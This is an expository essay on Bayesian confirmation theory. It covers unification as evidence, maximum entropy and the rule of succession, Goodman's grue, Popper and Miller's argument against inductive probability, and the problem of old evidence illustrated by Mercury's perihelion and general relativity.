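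In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid describe the complaint that someone could gain support merely by joining two unrelated theories. But joining unrelated theories leaves their phenomena independent, so U is zero. To gain support, the rival has to add a coincidence, as in the last column of the table. According to Castellani and colleagues, Jonah Schupbach, in a 2005 reply to Lange, and later Myrvold both accepted that such hypotheses gain support, and held that this seems wrong only to someone who already assumes that unification must explain something to count as evidence.

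Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, distinguishes two kinds of unification. Mutual information unification makes phenomena informative about each other, and common origin unification traces them to one source. The two often occur together. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin listed 13 phenomena that each yield a value for Avogadro's number, which fixes how many atoms are in a given amount of a substance. If atoms exist, the 13 values must agree because they measure the same thing, whereas their agreement would be a coincidence if matter were continuous.

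Another of Lange's examples, the diagnosis of a patient with pleurisy and a facial rash, shows that one kind of unification can occur without the other. Lupus can cause both symptoms, but the patient might instead have flu, which can cause the pleurisy, and an unrelated disease that causes the rash. Only lupus gives the symptoms a common origin. But we can suppose that lupus patients with pleurisy are no more likely than other lupus patients to have the rash, in which case U is no higher for lupus than for the pair of diseases.

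The difference here is how common the diseases are. Suppose lupus and the other two diseases each affect one person in 1,000. If the other two occur independently, one person in a million has both. If the symptoms are as likely with lupus as with the pair, lupus is then 1,000 times as probable as the pair. But if lupus affected only one person in a million and each of the others one in 100, the pair would be 100 times as probable as lupus. Myrvold says it would be a mistake to favour the single disease merely because it provides a common origin for the symptoms.

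A general theory about a disease can still unify the symptoms in the informational sense. Suppose half the patients in a clinic have a disease, each symptom appears in 90% of them and 10% of the rest, and the symptoms are independent within each group. Each symptom then occurs in half of all patients, and both occur in 41%, compared with 25% if they were independent across the clinic. Many patients' records can therefore support the theory that such a disease exists, even though the combination of symptoms adds nothing extra to the diagnosis of one patient.

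Blanchard agrees that conditioning gives no extra credit for a common origin, but argues that the prior can. A hypothesis that explains several things has a higher prior if its explanations support one another. Flu doesn't make the second disease any more likely, so the prior of the pair is a product of two small numbers. The lupus hypothesis uses the same explanation twice, so only one small number enters its prior. Myrvold doubts that this justifies a general preference for common origins, since a common origin can be implausible for other reasons, as a moving Earth was for Ptolemy. He is willing to defend only the maxim that one should give low priors to things one considers improbable, which he admits is "utterly empty".

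Castellani and colleagues argue that updating can also support common origins, if the evidence includes the fact that scientists found a unified theory. Suppose physicists give a 10% probability to some domain having a unified description. If it does, they have a 50% chance of finding a unified theory that fits the data, and if it doesn't, a 5% chance. Finding one raises the 10% to 53%. If they were equally likely to find one either way, the 10% would not change. Castellani and colleagues use this to explain why conspiracy theories gain no support by connecting everything, since people can always invent a theory that does. But the argument requires an estimate of how easily scientists could have found a unified theory that was wrong, which is hard to make for a domain like quantum gravity.

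### Unification as explanation

Some philosophers value unification for the understanding it gives. Michael Friedman (not the Kenneth Friedman of the die problem) proposed in 1974 that a theory explains by reducing the number of independent phenomena we must accept as brute facts. Philip Kitcher held in 1981 and 1989 that a theory explains by deriving many facts from the same few strict patterns of argument.

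Neither idea needs probabilities, and both can apply where Myrvold's measure shows no unification. If a theory with all its constants fixed entails two phenomena, each has probability 1 given the theory, so neither can make the other more probable. Yet in Newton's theory with all its constants fixed, the tides and the Moon's orbit follow from one law.

A theory that would explain a great deal can be worth developing even when it is improbable. Myrvold grants this, but denies that explanatory power makes the theory more credible. Someone who adds a bonus for explanation after conditioning no longer follows Bayes' rule. Myrvold discusses a compromise from Peter Lipton, who suggested that people judge explanations more easily than likelihoods, and so can use their judgments of explanation as a rough guide to likelihoods. Where the two disagree, as they may for the two symptoms, Myrvold would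 use the calculation to correct the judgment of explanation.

Patrick's *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue* raises a difficulty for the Bayesian measures. If unification contributes to confirmation, then logically equivalent bodies of evidence should be equally unified. But "the first dial shows 7" and "the second dial shows 7" are together equivalent to the single statement "both dials show 7". As two statements, they give A no support separately and 0.86 bits through U. As one statement, the evidence gives A the same 0.86 bits directly, with nothing left to unify. This isn't a contradiction, because Myrvold deliberately defines the measure for a set of separate statements. But it means that U describes where a theory's support comes from, given one way of dividing up the evidence, and that the total support is the same whether or not unification is counted separately.

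### Alamino's definition and the place of simplicity

In the 2010 paper, Alamino defines unification by the questions a theory answers. One theory is more *powerful* than another if it answers all the same questions and more. A *unified* theory answers two sets of questions together. Alamino acknowledges that this definition includes trivial unions, such as putting hydrodynamics and genetics in one book, though few people would call that true unification.

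Alamino separates real unification from the trivial kind by counting the constants that a theory takes from experiment. Of two theories that answer the same questions, the one with fewer constants is more *fundamental*. A trivial union has at least as many constants as either of its parts. By this standard, Alamino considers string theory more fundamental than loop quantum gravity, another attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum physics, because string theory should in principle allow physicists to calculate many constants that they now measure.

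Alamino then puts the preference for fundamental theories into the prior:

P(T) = P(α) P(π|α),

where T is the theory, α its laws and π its set of constants. The equation is just the rule for multiplying probabilities. Alamino proposes that the first factor should be smaller for more complex laws and the second smaller for more constants, but doesn't derive either preference or say how strong it should be. The two can also conflict, since Alamino expects theories with fewer constants to have more complex laws. "The function is a polynomial" is easy to state but leaves infinitely many coefficients to measure, while "the function is sin x" leaves none and specifies every coefficient.

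Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, also puts simplicity in the prior, along with scientists' other judgements of plausibility before they see a result. He uses this to explain how scientists who reason by Bayes' theorem can still disagree about a theory. He holds that a prior should ultimately reflect how often similar theories have succeeded. A preference for simple theories would then rest on their past record, and expecting that record to continue is again induction. Copernicus's pupil Rheticus assumed instead that nature does nothing without purpose. Myrvold finds no empirical support for such a principle, since nature as we observe it is frugal in some respects and extravagant in others.

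In the dial example, the trivial union is theory B, which has two digits to set where A has one. When the digits match, Bayes' theorem favours A over B by a factor of 10 without any prior preference for fewer constants. A prior that also favoured A for having fewer constants would penalise B twice, because averaging over adjustable constants already penalises it. Favouring A requires a special prior only against the theory that the dials are independent but happen to agree. That theory has one digit to set, like A, so counting constants can't separate them. The first factor could separate them if "and they happen to agree" made the laws more complex, but complexity depends on the language used to state the laws.

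Bayes' theorem therefore yields the factor of 10, but A's prior and the low prior of a lucky agreement are inputs that maximum entropy doesn't supply. With no constraints, maximum entropy makes the two dials independent, just as it made the successes and failures of a law independent. It therefore amounts to theory B and gives A no weight of its own.

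## Ten heads in a row: what maximum entropy leaves out of induction

With no constraints, maximum entropy made the instances of a law independent of one another, and the two dials as well. To see how this affects learning, suppose someone is about to toss an unfamiliar coin eleven times. Maximum entropy gives each of the 2^11, or 2,048, possible sequences of heads and tails the same probability.

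The first ten tosses all land heads. Conditioning removes every sequence that begins differently, which leaves one that ends in heads and one that ends in tails. These two were equally probable at the start and still are, so the probability of another head is 1/2, as it would be after a thousand heads.

### Two uniform priors

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a different uniform prior. Let θ be the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads on any toss, and suppose that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally probable. A coin with bias θ gives n heads in a row with probability θ^n, so the overall probability of n heads is

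∫₀¹ θ^n dθ = 1/(n + 1).

Ten heads in a row have probability 1/11 and eleven have probability 1/12, so the probability of another head after ten is (1/12)/(1/11), or 11/12. After n heads in a row, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes Laplace's application of the rule to the sunrise. Taking history to be 1,826,213 days long, Laplace offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood the cause of days and seasons could be far more confident.

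We can call these the sequence prior and the bias prior. Both are uniform, and someone who holds either one can follow Bayes' rule perfectly, but only the bias prior allows learning. It makes every number of heads from 0 to 11 equally probable. The sequence of eleven heads therefore gets 1/12, while the eleven sequences with exactly one tail share 1/12 and get 1/132 each. This makes eleven heads 11 times as probable as ten heads followed by a tail.

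Entropy doesn't settle which prior to use. The sequence prior has the highest possible entropy over sequences, at 7.62 nats compared with 6.39 for the bias prior. But the bias prior has the highest possible entropy over the number of heads, at 2.48 nats compared with 1.92 for the sequence prior.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), compared the same two measures in an artificial language for describing individuals and their properties. If every complete description of the individuals has equal weight, the next individual has a given property with probability 1/2, even after 100 individuals that all had it. Carnap rejected this measure because adopting it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He chose instead the measure that gives equal weight to each *structure*, which for the coin means each number of heads.

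Carnap also required that the order of the individuals make no difference, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. He found the reasons for it compelling, but it can't be used to choose between the two priors, because both satisfy it. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of tosses assigns probabilities as if the coin had a fixed, unknown bias, with some prior over its value. The sequence prior puts all the probability on a bias of 1/2, so, as with the die, it suits only someone who is sure that the coin is fair.

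Carnap said that the choice of equal weights on structures could be justified only by its consequences, and he offered no argument from indifference for it. He chose this measure because it allows learning from experience. That is sensible for someone who already wants to learn from experience, but it doesn't answer Hume's question of why anyone should.

### Which outcomes to count

The bias prior has a similar ambiguity. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, replacing each one, and the first ten are red. If the possible outcomes are "red" and "not red", Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or 0.917, for another red ball. If they are red, white and blue, with a uniform prior over the three proportions, the answer is 11/13, or 0.846. In general, if a property covers w of the k basic kinds, and s₁ of s observed individuals have it, Carnap's measure gives the next individual a probability of

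(s₁ + w)/(s + k).

Applying Laplace's rule separately to each colour leads to contradiction, as Carnap noted, because the probabilities add up to more than 1. Before any draw, red, white and blue would each have probability 1/2. After ten red balls, their probabilities would be 11/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

A person can avoid the contradiction by treating "not red" as two kinds. Relative entropy can accommodate this with a prior of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for the rest, but the person has to decide that there are two kinds before minimising it.

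The outcomes of a continuous quantity can't be listed and counted, so entropy needs a reference measure, a rule for how much weight each interval gets. This applies even to the coin's bias, θ. If we write θ as sin²φ and let the angle φ be uniform between 0 and 90 degrees, we get a prior that Harold Jeffreys recommended in 1946. The probability of another head after n heads in a row is then (n + 1/2)/(n + 1), which is 0.955 for ten heads. Martin and colleagues ask why two priors that are both meant to express ignorance should give different answers from the same data.

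Their own method uses no prior, and its answers generally lie between those of Laplace and Jeffreys. It still assumes that the chance of success is the same on every trial. Someone who doubts that the future will resemble the past would not grant that assumption.

### Grue and the eleventh toss

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that counting also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Goodman called an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If past cases support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" equally, which implies that the emeralds nobody examines before the date are blue.

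A coin example makes the difficulty precise. A toss lands "hails" if it is one of the first ten and shows heads, or if it comes later and shows tails. If the first ten tosses all land heads, they also all land hails. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias towards hails, the probability that the eleventh toss lands hails is then 11/12. Hails on the eleventh toss means tails, so the probability of heads is 1/12.

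Switching from heads to hails only relabels the eleventh toss, so it assigns the same 2,048 probabilities to the sequences in a different order. The two bias priors therefore have the same entropy, 6.39 nats, and maximum entropy gives no reason to choose one over the other. Exchangeability rules out the hails prior only if we apply the condition to heads and tails. Under the hails prior, ten heads followed by a tail have a probability of 1/12, but a tail followed by ten heads has a probability of only 1/660. If we apply the condition to hails instead, it rules out Laplace's prior.

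Whether a definition has to mention a particular toss depends on which word we start with. Someone who grew up with "hails" would define "heads" as landing hails in the first ten tosses and not landing hails later. Most people are sure that "heads" is the more natural description. They may well be right, but the probability calculus doesn't contain that judgement.

### Hume's problem as a choice of prior

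A person can also give some probability to a strict law, such as "this coin always lands heads". Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, describes a prior due to Jeffreys that gives half the probability to such a law and spreads the other half evenly over the bias. Ten heads raise the probability of the law to

(1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2 × 1/11) = 11/12.

The next toss is then heads with probability 11/12 + 1/12 × 11/12, or about 0.993. The table compares this prior with the others and includes a hails version of each prior that learns from past tosses.

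| Prior | Probability of ten heads, judged in advance | Probability of heads on toss eleven |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences equal | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| Uniform over the bias towards heads | 0.091 | 0.917 |
| Uniform over the bias towards hails | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Half on "always heads", half uniform | 0.545 | 0.993 |
| Half on "always hails", half uniform | 0.545 | 0.007 |

As the middle column shows, ten heads favour the bias prior over the sequence prior by 93 to 1. Someone who starts with even odds between the two priors then gives another head a probability of 0.912. So a person needn't be convinced of induction at the start, as long as they give some weight to a prior that lets past tosses inform predictions.

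The evidence can't distinguish the heads versions from the hails versions, because each hails version gives ten heads the same probability as its counterpart. Someone who gives equal weight to the heads and hails versions of the bias prior arrives at 1/2 again. To expect another head, a person must have favoured heads over hails from the start. The past success of predicting heads doesn't justify this, since predictions of hails have succeeded just as often. This is Hume's problem in Bayesian form, because the expectation that the future will resemble the past in one respect and not another comes from the prior.

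*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) goes further and argues that probabilistic induction is impossible because rivals that both entail the evidence keep their prior odds, as they did in Alamino's case. The premise is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. Someone who initially considers "always heads" 100 times as probable as "always hails" will still do so after ten heads, and will confidently expect another head.

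Any rule for predicting the eleventh toss from the first ten, such as "predict whichever side has come up more often" or the reverse, is right in exactly 1,024 of the 2,048 possible eleven-toss sequences. The same is true of learning in general. By the "no free lunch" theorems of computer science, all learning methods do equally badly on unseen cases when we average over every possible target.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) considers rules that assign yes or no to each of 128 inputs. After a learner has seen 64 of the answers, 2^64 rules still fit, about 2 × 10^19. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Neural networks with a strong bias towards simple rules predicted well when the true rule was simple, and poorly when it was very complex.

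The theorem gives every target equal weight, which is the same assumption as the sequence prior. It therefore shows only that someone who considers all possibilities equally probable has no reason to expect any method to work, not that learning is hopeless.

### Local facts and the logic of consistency

What to predict after ten red cards in a row depends on the pack and how the cards are drawn. If the dealer shuffled ten red and ten black cards together and hasn't replaced any, the next card is certain to be black. If the dealer drew each card from a freshly shuffled full pack, the probability of red is 1/2. If the pack came from a joke shop, it may contain mostly red cards, so red is a good bet.

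Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that all induction works this way. To license any induction, a system of inductive inference must restrict what can happen more tightly than logical consistency does. Such a restriction is a claim about the world, so the system applies only where the claim is true. Philosophers once hoped that a principle of the uniformity of nature would hold everywhere, but according to Norton, every version proved either false or too hedged to have any content. He concludes that no rules of induction are universal and that inductions are licensed by local facts.

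Norton accepts Bayesian methods where suitable facts support them, as when a physical theory supplies the chances, but he objects to using probabilities without such facts. Peter van Inwagen, for example, used probabilities this way to address why there is anything at all. He argued that only one possible world is empty and infinitely many are not, so spreading probability evenly over worlds gives zero probability to there being nothing. Norton considers this a fallacy, because so strong a conclusion can't come from knowing nothing.

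The alternative is to represent complete ignorance by a "neutral" degree of support that is the same for every proposition that could be true or false. For the urn, "red", "white" and "white or blue" would all have equal support. Probabilities can't all be equal in this way unless some of them are zero, because the probability of "white or blue" is the sum of the probabilities of "white" and "blue". On this view, the clash between 1/2 and 1/3 for red arises from using probabilities to represent ignorance when they aren't suited to it.

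Norton's account explains scientific practice well. Chemists can learn the melting point of bismuth from one pure sample, but they can learn little about wax in general from one candle, because samples of an element are alike and waxes are mixtures. But chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike, and that induction relied on earlier generalisations. The chain of justification either continues indefinitely or ends in an assumption that no induction supports. Norton's account identifies the assumptions behind each inference more precisely than a universal principle would, but it doesn't give Hume's sceptic a reason to accept a first induction.

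In *Hume's Problem* (2000), Colin Howson reached a related conclusion from within the Bayesian tradition. He accepted Hume's argument and treated Bayesian inference as a logic of consistency. We can use deductive logic to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Howson argued that probability theory plays the same role for degrees of belief, with the priors as the premises. An argument with an inductive conclusion therefore needs an inductive assumption in its priors.

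Unlike Norton, Howson keeps probability as the general framework. But both would say that expecting another head is reasonable given certain assumptions, which neither Bayes' rule nor maximum entropy provides.

### Symmetry, program length and coherence

Jaynes accepted the result for the sequence prior but denied that it was a defect. In a discussion of *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, one participant cites Jaynes's name for a reasoner with this prior, the "poorly informed robot". The robot knows which sequences are possible but knows nothing that connects one toss with another, so it has no reason to treat the first ten as a guide to the eleventh. If we know that the tosses share a physical cause, we should include that in the information we give the robot.

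Jaynes also tried to derive priors from the symmetries of a problem. *Prior Probabilities* derived a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) this way for an unknown chance of success θ. Once both outcomes have occurred, this prior makes the chance of another success equal to the observed frequency of success. Updating it on one success and one failure gives Laplace's uniform prior. Jaynes could therefore interpret 11/12 as the answer for someone who already knows that both heads and tails are possible.

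This is a good account of how to choose between the priors when we have the relevant knowledge. But knowing that a shared cause stays the same from toss to toss means knowing something about future tosses as well as past ones. Maximum entropy can preserve that information but can't supply it, as we also saw with the long sequences of die rolls.

Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s to avoid case-by-case judgement with one prior for every problem. Ruffini (2009), in *Reality as simplicity*, gives the definition. Choose a universal computer U, one that can run any program. The prior weight of a string of data x is

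P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over all the programs p that print x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate. Suppose that "print heads for ever" takes 10 bits and "print ten heads, then tails for ever" takes 20. The prior odds are then 2^10, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of heads.

Those lengths depend on the computer. A machine with hails among its basic instructions could reverse which program is shorter, and so reverse the odds. Either machine can simulate the other by running a translation program, so the shortest programs for any string differ in length by at most a constant. That constant matters little for very long strings, but ten tosses make a short one, and a 20-bit translator could change the odds by a factor of about a million. Ruffini also points out that no procedure can compute the length of the shortest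 program in general, and calls it a mystery why simple models predict well. Solomonoff's prior assumes a preference for simplicity but doesn't explain why that preference works.

Costa defends Jaynes in another way, by changing what an answer to Hume has to achieve. On this account, induction is logic extended to incomplete information. Its goal is coherence between beliefs and evidence, which requires no proof that nature is uniform. If the sun fails to rise tomorrow, we will revise our expectation using the same rule that supported it. Costa describes Laplace's answer to the sunrise problem as the assignment that "maximizes coherence".

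But the table contains five coherent priors, including one whose predictions never change and two that make tails more likely, so coherence can't be what makes 11/12 better than 1/12. Costa also appeals to results showing that, under broad conditions, coherent beliefs approach the truth in the long run. The sequence prior doesn't meet those conditions, since even an endless run of heads wouldn't change its predictions. Costa acknowledges that logic doesn't determine the prior and that treating a list of hypotheses as complete is an idealisation. With those concessions, Costa's position is close to Howson's.

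Keynes, Carnap and Jaynes all hoped in some form that logical structure would fix the priors. According to *Inductive Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now generally regard that idea as fatally flawed.

### Popper and Miller's argument

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, tried to show that no choice of prior can help. Let h be a hypothesis and e the evidence, and measure the support that e gives to h by the change in its probability, P(h|e) − P(h). Any hypothesis is equivalent to the conjunction of two weaker statements:

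h = (h or e) and (h or not-e).

The statement "h or e" follows from e, so Popper and Miller attributed e's support for it to deduction. They took "h or not-e" to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. It is the weakest statement that implies h when combined with e, and it shares no consequences with e except logical truths. They argued that if induction works, e should raise the probability of "h or not-e".

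In fact e lowers it. The statement "h or not-e" is false only when e is true and h is false, so its prior probability is

P(h or not-e) = 1 − P(e)(1 − P(h|e)).

Once we learn e, the statement can be true only if h is, so its new probability is P(h|e). The change is

P(h|e) − 1 + P(e)(1 − P(h|e)) = −(1 − P(e))(1 − P(h|e)).

This is negative unless e was already certain or e makes h certain. The changes in the two parts add up to the change in h, so any increase in the probability of h comes from "h or e".

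Let e be ten heads in the first ten tosses and h a head on the eleventh. Under the bias prior, learning e raises the probability of h by 55/132, from 1/2 to 11/12. It raises the probability of the part "h or e" by 65/132 and lowers that of "h or not-e" by 10/132, from 131/132 to 121/132.

The algebra is correct, so critics have mostly attacked the division of h. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains that many consequences of h follow from neither e nor "h or not-e" alone, only from the two together. One example is the prediction of an eleventh head, which goes beyond the first ten tosses and rises in probability, yet isn't a consequence of "h or not-e". Popper and Miller challenged their critics to give a better definition of a hypothesis's excess content, but a critic can show that a definition is wrong without having a replacement.

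The loss of 10/132 also has a harmless explanation. "Heads on toss eleven, or else not ten heads before it" was almost certain in advance because ten heads in a row were unlikely. Once they occur, the statement can be true only if toss eleven lands heads, so its probability falls.

Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, objects to calling the gain in the other part, "h or e", purely deductive. In two numerical examples with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence, the probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2. But the probability of "h or e" rises by 0.3 in the first example and 0.1 in the second, so the evidence supports h in the first and counts against it in the second. Logic guarantees that "h or e" becomes certain once we learn e, but how far its probability has to rise depends on its prior, which deduction alone doesn't determine.

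The sequence prior gives a further reason to doubt that the division isolates induction. Under that prior, the probability of an eleventh head stays at 1/2, because "h or e" gains almost 0.5 and "h or not-e" loses the same amount. The conclusion of Popper and Miller's theorem is therefore the same for a person who learns from ten heads and a person who learns nothing.

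## General relativity in 1915: new theories and old evidence

Someone who tosses a coin eleven times can list every possible sequence beforehand and then learn the outcomes one by one. Scientists often can't list every possible theory beforehand, and they often have the evidence before they have the theory that explains it. Urbain Le Verrier reported the anomaly in Mercury's orbit 56 years before Einstein formulated general relativity in November 1915.

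### Evidence that was already certain

Einstein calculated that Mercury's perihelion should advance by an extra 43 arc-seconds a century, and astronomers had measured 45, give or take 5. He wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations, and physicists have treated the anomaly as strong evidence for the theory ever since. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that a Bayesian can't agree with them. Let T be the theory and E the anomaly. Everyone was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1. That makes P(E|T) = 1 as well, and Bayes' theorem gives

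P(T|E) = P(T) × 1/1 = P(T).

Allowing for a little doubt about the observations hardly helps, because if P(E) is 0.99, learning E can multiply the theory's probability by at most 1/0.99, an increase of about 1%. The Bayes factor of 28.6 for Mercury came from treating the measurement as if nobody had made it yet.

*A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger, 2015) follows the philosopher Ellery Eells in separating two puzzles. The first is why Einstein's confidence rose in November 1915, and the second is why physicists can still cite the anomaly as evidence long after they took it into account.

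### Learning what a theory implies

Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that Einstein did learn something that November, namely that the theory implies the anomaly. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this discovery, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Garber therefore treated "T implies E" as a separate statement that a person can doubt, and proved that learning it can raise the probability of T.

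Suppose that before doing the calculation Einstein gives probability 0.4 to the theory implying the observed advance, 0.4 to it implying that there is no such advance, and 0.2 to it implying neither. The theory is false if it implies no such advance, because the advance has been observed. In the other two cases he gives it a probability of 0.5, so its overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The calculation raises this to 0.5 because it rules out the possibility that the theory is wrong about Mercury.

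Garber had shown only that such an increase is possible. In the same year, Richard Jeffrey gave conditions that guarantee it. The main one is that supposing the theory settles the matter, one way or the other, must not make the theory less probable. This condition is stronger than necessary. In the example, the theory has a probability of only 0.25 on that supposition, yet the calculation still supports it. John Earman noticed that if the two possible implications are equally probable, Jeffrey's condition requires the right one to at least double the theory's probability, so no theory that starts above 1/2 can satisfy it. Sprenger objects that the condition treats a theory's boldness as a reason to believe it, although a theory with more content can be false in more ways.

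In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced implication with explanation. Their reasoner learns whether the theory explains the evidence satisfactorily and whether its nearest competitor does. Under four assumptions about these two possibilities, learning that the theory explains the evidence satisfactorily raises its probability, however certain the evidence already is. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that Hartmann and Fitelson's solution and Sprenger's are each either unsound or insufficiently motivated.

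Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects Garber's approach. He argues that "T implies E" is a mathematical truth, so a person who doubts it while giving other logical truths probability 1 shows "selective blindness". The approach also changes what the evidence was. Einstein and later physicists said that Mercury's motion confirmed the theory, whereas on Garber's account a mathematical result did. Howson grants that the calculation caused the increase in confidence, but denies that a cause of belief has to be the evidence for it.

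That objection is fair if the question is what counts as evidence today. It is less convincing for November 1915, when the only thing that changed was that Einstein finished a calculation. To describe that month, a Bayesian has to allow for people who haven't yet worked out what their theories imply.

### Supposing that nobody had seen the anomaly

Other Bayesians keep the anomaly as the evidence and calculate its probability for someone who doesn't know about it. Howson once defended this counterfactual view. It is hard to say what else this imagined person knows. Physicists who forgot the anomaly but remembered the search for Vulcan could easily work out what they had forgotten. Going back to a time before anyone had observed the anomaly doesn't help, because nobody had the theory then.

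Sprenger combines this view with Garber's. He imagines a scientist who understands the theory's principles but doesn't know the full record of observations. Let R be the statement that the theory implies the anomaly. He assumes, among other things, that if the theory is false, R has no bearing on the anomaly. He compares this to a friend who has cancelled a ski trip and says he would have bought a new jacket if he had gone. The remark shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether he will buy one.

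Suppose the scientist gives the theory a probability of 0.2 and R a probability of 0.3, independently of each other. The anomaly is certain if the theory is true and implies it, has a probability of 0.1 if the theory is true but doesn't imply it, and 0.05 if the theory is false. Then P(E|T) is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so the anomaly alone raises the theory's probability from 0.2 to 0.65, and learning R raises it further to 0.83. If someone has adjusted the theory to fit the anomaly, R is certain once E is known, and learning R adds nothing. This is a sensible way to distinguish Einstein's theory from the Newtonian rivals with a constant to adjust.

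Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that the real Einstein knew about the anomaly throughout. The puzzle was how an insight made someone who already knew about the anomaly more confident, but Sprenger's calculation describes someone who didn't know about it.

Sprenger later based a wider account of statistical models on supposition. *Supposition and (Statistical) Models* (2023) replies that this account confuses two kinds of supposition. For example, if Newton's theory is true after all, Mercury's orbit still advances by the extra 43 arc-seconds, because astronomers have measured it. But if Newton's theory *had been* true, the orbit probably wouldn't have advanced by that extra amount. Only the second supposition gives the anomaly a low probability, and it concerns a world other than the one we believe we are in.

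Howson came to think that the counterfactual view is inconsistent for anyone who treats probabilities as a person's actual degrees of belief, since a person who knows E must believe it to degree 1. He instead treats a probability as a relation, like those in logic, between a statement and a specified body of information. That information can leave out the anomaly no matter who knows about it. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, also argues that Glymour makes an elementary error, and that Bayesians can learn from old data just as logicians can.

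This reply best explains why the anomaly still counts as evidence. It still needs a prior, because only a low prior can keep a hypothesis tailored to the data, like the creationist's account of the fossils, from becoming probable. For relativity, Howson relies on physicists' opinion that the theory was serious.

He also simplifies by using the anomaly's probability under classical physics as its probability if relativity is false, because classical physics was the only serious rival. This gives a Bayes factor of many millions. But relativity could also have been false because some theory that nobody had thought of was true. Suppose such theories had a tenth of the probability not assigned to relativity, and gave the anomaly a probability of 0.2. The anomaly would then have a probability of about 0.02 if relativity were false, and the Bayes factor would be only about 50.

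### A theory on nobody's list

In 1900 general relativity was one of the theories nobody had thought of. A physicist who divided all the probability among the theories then known would have given it a probability of zero, which neither conditioning nor maximum entropy can raise.

Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists reserve some probability for the catch-all hypothesis that every theory under consideration is false. Salmon explains in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that, on Shimony's view, this reserve should be fairly large, because science is hard and the successful theory has often been one that nobody had conceived when scientists were choosing among its predecessors. But it is hard to judge how probable a piece of evidence is under the catch-all, which covers every future theory, including some that would make the evidence certain and some that would rule it out. Salmon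 says that to average over them, we would have to guess the future history of science.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, use the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. In a careful kitchen, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and in a careless one 20%. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01^5, or 10^(−10), for a careful kitchen and 0.2^5, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If the inspector considers only these hypotheses and starts with even odds, the odds that the kitchen is careless become 3.2 million to 1. But five infected dishes out of five would be surprising even for a careless kitchen, and the inspector realizes that the test strips might be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive.

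Suppose she began with a probability of 0.45 for each kind of kitchen and 0.1 for the catch-all. She then moves 0.01 from the catch-all to contaminated strips, leaving 0.09. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 0.01 × 1 for contaminated strips and 0.45 × 0.00032, or 0.000144, for a careless kitchen. Contaminated strips are therefore about 69 times as probable as a careless kitchen, based on tests she saw before she thought of that explanation. She can't calculate the probability of contaminated strips, though, because she doesn't know how well the rest of the catch-all would have predicted five positives.

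| Probability of five positives under the remaining catch-all | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated strips | 0.986 | 0.905 | 0.522 | 0.100 |
| Careless kitchen | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Remaining catch-all | 0 | 0.081 | 0.470 | 0.899 |

So the evidence and her priors put the probability of contaminated strips anywhere from 0.10 to 0.99. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends that scientists report such a range when credible assumptions don't narrow it, and that decision-makers learn to use it. Wenmackers and Romeijn similarly use a set of probability functions for the catch-all. They also supplement Bayes' rule with a second updating rule, which gives a new hypothesis some probability while keeping the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities fixed.

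### Where the new probability comes from

Earman had considered the same idea in 1992, calling the catch-all "a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories", but he had doubts about it. One was that the probability left for new theories keeps shrinking. If each new theory takes half of what is left of a catch-all that began at 0.1, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets about 0.0001, only because it came later. He also thought the procedure was a poor description of scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory can change scientists' opinions of all the old ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the shrinking probabilities by not giving the catch-all a definite probability.

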